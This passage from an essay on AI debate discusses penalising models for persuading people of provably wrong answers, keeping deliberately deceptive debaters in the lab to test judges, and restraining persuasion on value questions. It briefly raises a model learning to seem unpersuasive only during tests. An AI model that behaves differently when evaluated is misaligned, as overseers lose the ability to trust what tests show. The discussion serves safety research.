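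The author sketches a remedy in which the developer penalises the model for winning people's approval of a provably wrong answer. In terms of the invented ratings, this would lower the wrong side's rating and leave the right side's unchanged, which is the change that raised the judge's accuracy to 91%. The method requires questions with provable answers, so the developer would have to hope that the restraint carried over to other questions. The model might also learn to seem unpersuasive only during tests. The author doubts that the method would work and isn't sure whether it would make AI safer or more dangerous.

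The aim itself is compatible with debate, though, because none of the proofs requires a debater that can win when it is wrong. Developers would still need some models that argue well for false claims, to test judges and train verifiers, but they could keep those models in the laboratory.

The case for suppression is strongest on questions like the forum author's, where nobody can prove who is right. A commenter on Barnes's essay thought that the gap between persuading and explaining correctly was widest in philosophy, because people know so little about what makes a philosophical explanation correct. Debate is also less useful on these questions, since a dispute about values may never narrow to a step that a judge can check, and UK AISI leaves value judgements out of its safety case. A developer could train a model to lay out the main positions on such questions without pressing for one,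 but still to argue as hard as it can about proofs and programs. This would do little to weaken debate as long as the restraint didn't spread to questions where a judge needs the model to take a side.
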